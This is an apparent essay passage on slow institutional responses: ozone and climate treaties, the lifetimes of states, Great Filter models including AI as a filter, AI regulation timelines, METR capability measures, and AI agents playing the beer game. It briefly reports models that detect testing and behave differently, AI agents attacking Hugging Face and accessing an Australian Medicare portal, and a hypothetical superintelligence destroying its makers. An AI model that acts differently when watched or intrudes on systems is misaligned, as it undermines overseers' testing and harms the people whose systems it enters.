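Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, five years after the ozone treaty, but greenhouse gas emissions have not clearly begun to fall. They reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to a United Nations report described in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent by 2030 to keep the overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as small as possible, but countries' pledges would cut them by only 5 to 8 per cent.

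A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, vehicle and steelworks that burns fossil fuel. CFC makers could also sell substitutes to the same customers, but coal companies can't use their mines to make solar panels. But many of the CFC substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

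The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the expected costs and benefits of two treaties for the United States. Official estimates put the cost of the Montreal Protocol at $21 billion and its benefits at more than $3 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, he cited a cost of $325 billion and benefits of $12 billion. This difference helps explain why the United States took the lead on the Montreal Protocol but never ratified Kyoto. The Kyoto figures are a poor guide to climate policy today because solar power has become far cheaper.

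People could also see the ozone hole on a map, while warming is gradual and hard to tell apart from ordinary weather. How much this mattered is less certain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the hole had little influence on the 1987 talks because nobody had yet established its cause. The hole probably did more to help governments strengthen the treaty afterwards.

### Counting the states that lasted

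Ostrom, Tainter and the researchers who studied aircraft carriers mostly chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. Ostrom looked mainly for institutions that had survived, and communities whose rules failed within a generation often left no records. Tainter tested his theory in detail on the Western Roman Empire, the Maya and the Chaco Canyon society of New Mexico, all of which collapsed. Societies that added just as many officials without harm would count against his theory, but a study of collapsed societies would miss them.

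A better approach is to record how long each of a large group of societies lasted. Scheffer and colleagues (2023) did this in *The vulnerability of aging states*, with the methods demographers use to study human deaths. Their sample covered 324 pre-modern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia.

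The rise fits Tainter's idea that problems build up within a society, and Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says droughts and disasters are often only triggers. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because old states may have learned to cope or the weaker ones may already have disappeared. If half of all new states have a 1 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half a 0.2 per cent chance, about five in six of the survivors after 200 years will be the lower-risk kind. The average risk will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.33 per cent a year, even though no state has become safer.

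Such sorting pushes the average risk down, so it can't explain why risk rises at first. Missing records might explain part of the rise. A kingdom that lasted 15 years is less likely to appear in a chronicle than one that lasted 300, so the risk for young states may have been higher than the data suggest. A state can also end through conquest or a coup while its farms, courts and towns carry on much as before, which would not count as a collapse in Tainter's sense.

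## Would any technological species face the same limits?

Nobody has found another technological species to study, so Scheffer's sample of 324 states and the beer game experiments cover only humans. Researchers have instead built general models of civilisations and tried to explain why we see no signs of any beyond Earth.

### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos about extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" Sandberg, Drexler and Ord explain the puzzle in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and most estimates suggest a spacefaring species could settle all of it in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If even a few such species had arisen long ago, we should see signs of them.

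The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that something, which he called the Great Filter, must stop almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads between the stars. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, list his nine steps, which run from a suitable star system through the origin of life, complex cells and tool use to settlement beyond the home planet. Humans have passed all but the last. If the hardest step was an early one, such as the origin of life, we have been lucky to pass it, but if it comes after a species develops technology, our prospects are poor.

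One version of a late filter is a gap between a species' technical power and its ability to govern that power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), says a technology can act as a filter only if virtually all advanced civilisations discover it and it ruins nearly all of them.

The second condition is very demanding, but a small risk can meet it if it persists. Suppose a million people on each planet can engineer a deadly germ, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending their civilisation. The combined risk is one in 1,000 per year. Half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000. But if better defences halved the yearly risk every 500 years, about half would survive indefinitely. Whether this technology is a filter therefore depends on whether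 species learn to make it safer.

### Energy use and a changing planet

*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models a population whose energy use lets it grow but also changes its planet. The simplest version has one energy source. A second adds a cleaner source that the population can switch to, and a third also lets changes to the planet cause further changes, as when melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more heat.

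A draft of the paper *Anthropocene Generalized* reports the same three kinds of outcome in every version of its model. Some populations settled smoothly at a level the planet could support, others boomed and then partly died off, and some collapsed to almost nothing. Switching to cleaner energy sometimes came too late, because the planet kept changing on its own.

The populations in the model have no minds and still overshoot, so overshoot doesn't require human psychology. The model can't predict how often real civilisations would collapse, because the share of runs that end in collapse depends on the growth rates and planets the modellers choose to try.

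### Growth that speeds up

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities. Wages, patents and crime tend to grow faster than a city's population, roughly in proportion to *N*^1.2, where *N* is the number of people. A city twice as large therefore produces about 15 per cent more per person. The researchers who found this pattern turned it into an equation for growth:

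*rate of growth of N* = *a* × *N*^*β* − *b* × *N*

The first term represents the resources a city produces, and the second represents what it needs to maintain its people. If *β* is 1, the city grows exponentially and its doubling time stays the same. If *β* is 1.2 and the city is large enough for maintenance to matter little, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. A city that first doubles in 100 years would next double in 87 years and then in 76. If this pattern continued, the city would double infinitely many times within about 770 years.

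No population can become infinite, so the city must run short of resources and collapse before then unless something changes. A major innovation, such as a new way of using energy, can restart the equation from new conditions. But the next cycle begins with more people, and the time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/*N*^(*β* − 1). If the population is ten times larger at the start of each cycle, the intervals before successive crises are 100, 63, 40, 25 and 16 years. A civilisation that needs 20 years to develop and spread an innovation would survive the first four crises but not the fifth. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout. It is a case of the delay limit in which the response lag stays the same while the time available shrinks.

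Wong and Bartlett say that if *β* is below 2, a civilisation could in theory last forever by meeting every deadline. That holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle instead multiplies the population by ten, the intervals in this example add up to 271 years, so the civilisation would need infinitely many innovations in that time.

A civilisation can avoid burnout if it recognises the danger and works out how to stop growing in time, a change they call a homeostatic awakening. Neither a collapsed civilisation nor one that had given up expansion would spread across the galaxy, so either outcome would help explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) had already argued that exponential growth cannot last and that slow-growing civilisations would not have reached us yet.

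Wong and Bartlett's examples of small awakenings include the ozone treaty, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. These show that people can recognise a danger and respond, but none required ending economic growth.

### Is the world like a city?

Wong and Bartlett write that there is "no evidence yet" for their hypothesis. The hypothesis assumes that the city equation is right, that the internet makes the whole world behave like one city, and that alien societies would follow the same pattern. In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (2024), Jackson and Criado-Perez object that a pattern among cities does not necessarily hold for a civilisation. Even cities differ. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than population. Jackson and Criado-Perez also argue that Babylon and Angkor collapsed locally, and that neighbouring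 societies then reused what remained.

Their complaint that the model leaves out learning and better government is less convincing, because an awakening is a kind of learning. But they do point out that Wong and Bartlett neglect how societies at different stages can learn from each other's crises, as countries did from Chernobyl, so that each need not discover the danger for itself.

*Scaling trajectories of cities* partly supports the growth equation. As Swedish cities grew, their total wages rose faster than their population. However, a doubling of a city's population over time went with a 9.4 per cent rise in average wages, while average wages were only 3.9 per cent higher in one city than in another half its size. Comparing large and small cities is therefore an unreliable way to predict how one city will develop, and even less reliable for predicting how a planet will.

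World population provides a more direct test. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth was speeding up when they wrote, but it peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, mainly because people have fewer children. Parents were not trying to prevent a collapse of civilisation when they had smaller families, so growth can slow without either the collapse or the deliberate awakening that Wong and Bartlett describe. Energy use and pollution can still rise when population growth slows.

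### AI as the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes a much faster filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He assumes that AI develops faster than space travel everywhere, because energy and materials limit rockets more than they limit software. Every species would then build an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, while it still lived on one planet. Unlike a species spread over several planets, such a species could not lose a planet and learn from the disaster. Garrett expects regulation to lag behind AI, partly because countries compete and some will bend the rules.

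From this he infers that technical civilisations last only 100 to 200 years. He combines the lifetime with optimistic guesses about how often civilisations arise:

*civilisations at any one time* = 0.01 per year × *lifetime in years*

The estimate is one or two civilisations in the whole galaxy, which is consistent with radio searches having found none so far. But the estimate uses a civilisation lifetime based on the assumption that disaster always strikes before a species settles other planets, and the lack of detections does not confirm that assumption. It is also consistent with many other causes of short lifetimes, or with new civilisations arising much less often.

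The same formula shows how reliable the filter would have to be. A rate of 0.01 per year means one new civilisation every century, or 100 million over 10 billion years if the rate were constant. If only one in a million escaped disaster, 100 would have had the chance to spread across the galaxy.

An AI that killed its makers would not necessarily leave the galaxy without signs of technology either. Garrett notes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and might spread through the galaxy. His filter therefore has to destroy the machines as well. A nuclear war started by automated weapons might do that, but a superintelligence that wiped out its makers and kept running would not.

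In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) estimates how easily such machines could spread. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space probably ever arose within reach of us. But he also expects the probes to be small and hard to detect, which makes their absence harder to confirm.

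### Obstacles that humans have already passed

Prokopenko and colleagues put the main obstacles much earlier, at the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. Both involve what they call an algorithmic bottleneck. A genetic code is useless without the cell machinery that reads it, but the cell needs the code to build that machinery. Similarly, a word is useless until other people understand it. In each case, the code and whatever reads it have to develop together, while errors and cheating keep disrupting them. The researchers suggest that evolution gets through such a bottleneck only along a narrow path, and that small disturbances push it off that path. They used game theory to explain why the path might be narrow, but did not simulate how life or language began.

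They also name short-termism as a generic obstacle for complex societies. They suggest that any species that can imagine the future may have trouble looking far enough ahead. They make this point in their discussion and glossary and do not derive it from their game theory. They acknowledge that they are generalising from the only known history of life. Their main argument also makes short-termism less necessary to explain why we see no other civilisations. If few planets ever produce language, we would see none however wisely the species with language behaved.

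The models differ in what they assume, and in how anyone could find out that they were wrong:

| Model | Main assumption | Result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Energy use changes the planet | Stability, die-off or collapse | Very little, since it allows every outcome |
| Wong and Bartlett | Civilisations grow like cities | Crises come ever faster | Growth that slows without a crisis or a deliberate change |
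| Garrett | Superintelligence comes before settling other planets | Lifetimes of 100–200 years | An old civilisation, biological or machine |
| Prokopenko and colleagues | A code and its reader must develop together | Few lineages reach language | Codes or languages that often arise independently |

Estimates of humanity's future can vary widely with the method, even within one paper. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), an economics discussion paper, treats the Industrial Revolution as the Great Filter. Based on limits on energy use, it estimates that economic growth would end in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after a superintelligence is invented. Its statistical arguments give humanity between 900 and 13,000 years.

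### An empty sky without a late filter

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations may need no special explanation. Suppose nine conditions must be met for a star to produce a civilisation, and the best guess is that each has a one in ten chance. The chance of meeting all nine is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. If those guesses were exact, an empty galaxy would be almost impossible.

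But suppose we know only that each chance lies somewhere between zero and 20 per cent. The average is still one in ten, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. Yet when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine chances at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases. A few low values are enough to make the product tiny, while draws that produce a crowded galaxy keep the average high.

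The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how often life begins. Allowing for it, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations, and at between 53 and 99.6 per cent afterwards, depending on which observations they include. The 52 per cent figure depends heavily on their own judgement of how uncertain the origin of life is. When they instead recombined other researchers' published guesses, they got about 30 per cent, so it would still be unsurprising if we were alone.

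In their calculation, the silence lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between seven and 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. The silence therefore favours a rare origin of life and is only very weak evidence that technological species destroy themselves. That conclusion could change if scientists learned much more about the early steps towards intelligent life. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars, for example, would make a rare origin of life less plausible and a later barrier, such as self-destruction, more plausible.

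### What might hold for other species

A late filter would have to stop nearly every technological species, including any whose members live for 1,000 years, breed slowly or pass on memories far more reliably than people do. The human evidence gives little reason to expect such uniform failure. Players improved at the beer game with practice, binding votes protected shared pools, and airlines became much safer. If performance varies this much within one species, a filter that relied on human-like short-termism would probably let many other species through.

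The limits from control theory are more general because they apply to any overseer, whether a person, an octopus or a computer. They do not imply that every species must lose control of what it builds, because a species can respond sooner, slow the problem's growth, act on forecasts, or choose not to build a system it cannot stop.

The models are most useful to humans for separating these general limits from the habits of human minds. They don't provide a failure rate that we could apply to ourselves. The case for a late filter is weak, but that is no reason to feel safe. Toby Ord helped to show that we can infer little about our survival from the empty sky. Naudé notes that Ord has separately estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord based that estimate on particular dangers on Earth, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

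## Is AI changing faster than governments and companies can respond?

Of the dangers on Ord's list, AI is the one whose pace is easiest to compare with that of regulation, because researchers publish figures for how fast it improves and laws are dated. Legal scholars had a name for the mismatch well before today's AI systems existed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he describes it as technology moving faster than governments can regulate it.

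Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* argues that legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, regulators struggle to update their rules, and courts are slow. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example of outdated air pollution law. The United States Congress tied clean-air requirements to a specific limit on ground-level ozone, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that limit periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd. But Congress could have avoided this by adding a sentence or two to the law, so an outdated rule doesn't always mean that technology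 moves too fast for the law.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Even if legislatures acted faster, they might not know what laws to pass. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects when it is new, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded in the economy to control easily. He called this the dilemma of control. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

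Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology gets harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it and those who gain from it resist changes. A town could have restricted cars more easily before anyone had built suburbs that depended on them.

The pacing problem is that governments and companies take a long time to respond to new technology. In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology's effects take a long time to appear, and correcting a mistake becomes more expensive during the wait. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve this, and preferred technologies that people could still change after finding the mistake.

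Some AI systems are already hard to withdraw. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a report by more than 100 experts, says that 23 per cent of the best-performing AI tools for biology could easily be misused. More than 60 per cent of those are fully open-source, so anyone can download and keep a copy. A regulator who later judges such a tool dangerous can stop the developer from distributing it, but can't recall the copies.

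The experts' report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, calls the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The release also says that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so even timely test results may be misleading.

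### How fast AI systems improve

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their progress, the task horizon. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at tasks that took people about 50 minutes. The longest task horizon of any model tested had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

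Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, down from 109 days with the old set. The revision also changed the scores of existing models. Two versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 35 and 57 per cent lower, while the newer GPT-5 scored 55 per cent higher. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

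Measurements of the longest task horizons are the least reliable. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a task horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. When a model passes nearly all of the hardest tasks in a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do.

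METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful.

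Two reanalyses have tested the reliability of METR's figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would matter little for estimating how fast an overseer must respond, because the delay limit depends on the doubling time and not on the starting level. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time.

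Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For an AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the length of the tasks AI can complete can double at a steady rate even while progress in its ability is speeding up or slowing down.

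A second measure, the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score and gives a similar result. The best score rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026, and since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the task horizon at 80 per cent success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The rule is based on models that METR had tested, so this agreement does not independently confirm the first result.

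### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating. They added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Some bans took effect six months later, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

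Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on the same day. Six days before the deadline, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

New York has moved faster. Its RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, will take effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after legislators introduced it. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. No comparable federal law is in force. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes the accord that American technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 as voluntary.

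Governments can act much sooner when officials already have the powers they need. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. They also argue that relying on old laws written for other purposes makes later reforms harder, just as hasty fixes make software harder to change.

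Some of the delay is a political choice. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. She also notes that the government has renamed its AI testing centre twice. Faster procedures would not make a government regulate sooner if it doesn't want to regulate, so the time a law takes is an imperfect measure of how quickly institutions can respond.

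### How long it takes to notice

A legislature can't respond to an incident that nobody has reported to it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. On 18 June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 12 weeks later.

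These are only two incidents, and the average delay across all incidents could be longer because some may still be undiscovered. A week's delay was far too long to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days, but it may be short enough to prevent the next attack.

People outside the companies also learn of new abilities late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. Anyone who judged the company's progress by its public models would have been months out of date.

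Companies can also fall behind in checking what their own systems produce. He and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in software, where AI writes code faster than people review it. If a company's agents propose 500 changes a week and its engineers can properly review 400, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After six months it reaches 2,600, and a new change has to wait more than six weeks for a review. The company could let the work pile up or hire more engineers, but it may be tempted to review each change less carefully. That would clear the backlog but remove much of the protection that review provides.

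Spending on agents can grow much faster than a company can hire reviewers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, 62 per cent more than in September. At that rate it would double about every six weeks, although one month's increase doesn't establish a trend, and higher spending doesn't necessarily produce more work to review. Companies can also have difficulty checking whole models. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic told investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

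### What the delay limit would imply

If the doubling time is four months, the basic delay limit of 1.44 doubling times is about 5.8 months. Responding to trends as well could at most double that limit, to just under a year. METR's doubling time of 89 days would give a basic limit of about four months, and its older figure of seven months would give about ten months.

| Response | Time taken | Number of four-month doublings |
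|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | 1 week | 0.06 |
| Australian government learns of the Medicare access | 12 weeks | 0.7 |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 months | 5.5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 63 months | 16 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first postponed high-risk duties | 79 months | 20 |

All the laws took far longer than 1.44 doublings. OpenAI and the Australian government were within that limit, but their figures cover only the time they took to notice a problem. In the Australian case, nearly half of the 5.8 months had passed before the government could begin to decide what to do.

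The comparison is only an illustration, because the task horizon does not measure harm. A model that can do a week's programming may harm nobody if few people have access to it and its safeguards work, while a cheap model limited to five-minute tasks could write millions of fraudulent emails. Harm could also grow faster than the task horizon. For example, a small improvement that makes a model just good enough to break into banks could cause a sudden increase in losses.

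A law that requires developers to test their models before release also applies to models that nobody had imagined when legislators wrote it, so governments don't need a new law for every new model. Once such a law is in place, the response lag is the time a regulator takes to enforce it, which might be weeks. The EU took five years to set up its system, and that delay matters most if the rules turn out to be wrong and legislators have to start again.

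Rules could also slow the growth in what AI models can do, as lockdowns slowed the spread of Covid-19. For example, a rule could limit the computing power that developers use for training. Companies have also sometimes paused training or delayed a release themselves.

### Could the doubling time get shorter?

AI could improve faster if it helps to build its successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 investigating whether this was already happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in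 the computing power used to train models did not explain it.

If growth in the task horizon sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and the delay limit would fall to about three months, compared with the two and a half months the investigation took.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

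Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a response quoted by The Indian Express that publishing the details could help others go faster. That may be true, but withholding them leaves governments relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

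Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and AI may speed up writing code while researchers still wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The November estimate makes that finding a weaker reason to expect slow change, although METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

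### Reasons to expect slower change

Companies are adopting AI much more slowly than the models are improving. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate the share would double in about 28 months. If harm grew with the number of firms using AI, the delay limit would be more than three years, which is long enough for New York's law but not for the EU's. But the figure doesn't measure how much each firm relies on AI, and an attack by a few agents doesn't require wide adoption.

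Models also do worse on real work than on tests. Naam estimates from company data that AI completes 80 per cent of research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths predicted from test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but he says the uncertainty in it does not much affect his conclusions.

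OpenAI's data show faster improvement when measured at a lower success rate. In March 2026, its agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 per cent of these, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which they succeeded about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

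The relevant success rate depends on the harm. A company is unlikely to replace an accountant with a system that fails half the time, so the slow growth at 80 per cent is the better guide to job losses. Someone trying to break into a computer network can make 100 attempts and needs only one to succeed, so lower success rates matter more for security.

Forecasts differ even more than the measurements do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. Their median date was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute has said that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating AI's progress on tests.

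After METR's November report, some forecasters moved their dates much closer. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. Even the people who worry most about such risks usually think they are a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and warns against plans that fail if it takes longer.

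According to the law firm Wiggin, the International AI Safety Report says it is plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. If a government proposed an AI law in December 2026 and took as long as the EU did to gain enforcement powers, it could begin enforcing the law in early 2032.

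## Can AI systems handle delayed consequences better than people?

Governments and companies that respond too slowly to AI might use AI to respond sooner. This would help only if AI systems avoid the mistakes people make when consequences arrive late. A long task horizon doesn't show that they avoid these mistakes, because even a long task can give quick feedback. A programmer, for example, can often find out within minutes whether a program runs. Researchers have therefore tested AI agents on tasks that are hard because of delay, including the beer game.

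### AI agents in the beer game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of AI agents playing all four roles with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models had costs about twice as high as the students', but newer ones that work through a problem before answering did much better. The best, a small model called Qwen-3 4B, cut costs by 77 per cent without any special help, and by up to 80 per cent when the researchers improved its instructions, told every agent what customers were buying and limited how much each could spend.

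Students are easy to beat at this game, though. In Sterman's original games, a simple ordering rule cut costs by about 90 per cent. The two sets of games differ in some details, but an overseer may not need AI to get lower costs than a human team.

The agents' results also varied widely between identical games. Over 30 games with the same demand and instructions, the costs of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. With Qwen-3 4B, orders in a given week varied little between games for retailers, more for wholesalers, and most for distributors and factories. The differences also grew over time, because an unusual order changes the stock that later orders respond to. They persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents must have caused them.

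Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. This didn't help. They concluded that the model makes systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on order, and that repeating the question reproduces these errors.

Two other measures did help. One limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which prevented panic buying. The other trained the model on many simulated games with random demand. The most successful version of this training scored each order by the agent's costs from that week until the end of the game, and reinforced orders that did better than the same agent's orders in parallel games. The training therefore handles much of the task of linking orders to their later costs, which a manager would have to do from memory.

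| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The second row is the least certain, because Long and colleagues put the saving from the limit at 22 per cent for this model in one place and 3 per cent in another. Setting such a limit also requires a good estimate of what customers will buy, which is easier to get in a simulation than in a real market. When the researchers trained the four agents separately, each on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Separate companies that keep their costs secret could not easily copy the successful version of the training.

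Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that AI agents behaved more like people. They repeated Croson and Donohue's known-demand version of the game with two DeepSeek models and two OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 per cent as they moved up the chain, and in every version the agents gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. The agents' orders still varied less than people's, with a median variance between 12 and 23, compared with 20 and 31 in two recent groups of human players.

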